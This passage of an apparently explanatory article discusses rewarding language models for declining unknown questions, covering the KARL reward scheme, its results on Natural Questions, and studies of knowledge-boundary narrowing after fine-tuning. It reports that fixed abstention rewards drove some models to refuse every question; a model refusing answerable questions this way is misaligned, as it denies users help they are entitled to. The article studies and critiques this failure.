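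That is the right choice for the current model, but training could change p. If RL raised it to 0.7, answering would score 0.4 on average. But if the model learns to decline fact B too early, it never produces the right town, so RL can't reward that answer and the fact stays unreliable.

### Rewards that follow the boundary

*KARL* found this problem in practice with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only wrong answers and refusals. The refusals then have the highest reward in the group, so GRPO makes them more likely. In some runs the model ended up refusing every question, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.

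The KARL method instead uses each group of eight answers to estimate whether the question is within the model's reach:

- If at least one answer is correct, correct answers earn 1, and both wrong answers and refusals earn −1.
- If none is correct, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to keep trying. In the second, every question uses the reward above. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, in percent.

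| Method | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| RL, fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

KARL gave more correct answers than the untrained model and far fewer wrong ones. But the paper's statement that the second stage doesn't sacrifice accuracy is hard to reconcile with its figures. The full method's rate of wrong answers was 14.7 points lower than with the first stage alone, but its rate of correct answers was also 7.9 points lower. Its rate of correct answers was 13.6 points lower than that of RL with the plain reward.

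Fact B would remain a difficult case. The reward would treat it as unknown in the roughly 45% of groups that contain no right answer. If the other seven samples are all attempts, declining earns about 0 on average and answering earns −0.81. Under the same assumption, answering is better once p passes about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed rewards. The result therefore depends largely on whether the first stage can raise p above 20% for a fact like B. Smaller groups make the estimate worse. With four answers, the chance of missing the right town rises to 67%, and in KARL's tests, groups of four reduced correct answers to 32.2%.

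### Is reliability bought with a narrower potential boundary?

A model can become more reliable on some facts while others become harder to elicit. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one general and one specialised in code. They split a subject into ever narrower topics and asked each model for more statements over up to 15 rounds. They measured accuracy as the share of distinct statements that another model judged to be real knowledge rather than filler.

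On deep learning, the coding model was more accurate at first, at 96.4% against the general model's 92.3%, but its accuracy fell 3.7 times as fast, and the general model had overtaken it by the tenth round. Of all the accepted statements from either model, the coding model produced 42.2% and the general model 57.7%. On probabilistic methods, a subject further from coding, the coding model produced 34.0% against 66.7% and was less accurate throughout.

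The paper attributes the pattern to RL and describes the result on probabilistic methods as catastrophic forgetting. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Qwen's coding models also had extra pretraining on code, and a model that lists fewer statements may still hold just as many facts. Each round required new statements, so the result can't be compared directly with the pass@k tests on short factual questions, in which RL did not clearly narrow the potential boundary.

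*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tests this more closely by tracking separate groups of facts in the same model. The table shows approximate accuracy, in percent, after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown facts only | 95 | 60 | 4–5 |
| HighlyKnown and Unknown facts | 80 | 43 | 14 |
| The same mix with self-distillation | 92 | 58 | 13 |

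Training only on well-known facts protected facts the model already stated reliably, but it cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to 4–5%. The researchers suggest that the model learned a retrieval method suited to strongly stored facts. WeaklyKnown facts made up only about 5% of the questions, so the loss was small overall. Self-distillation avoided most of this loss and kept nearly all the reliability, so developers may not have to accept the trade-off. These accuracies don't show whether repeated sampling would still find the WeaklyKnown facts, so the potential boundary may have moved much less than the last column implies.
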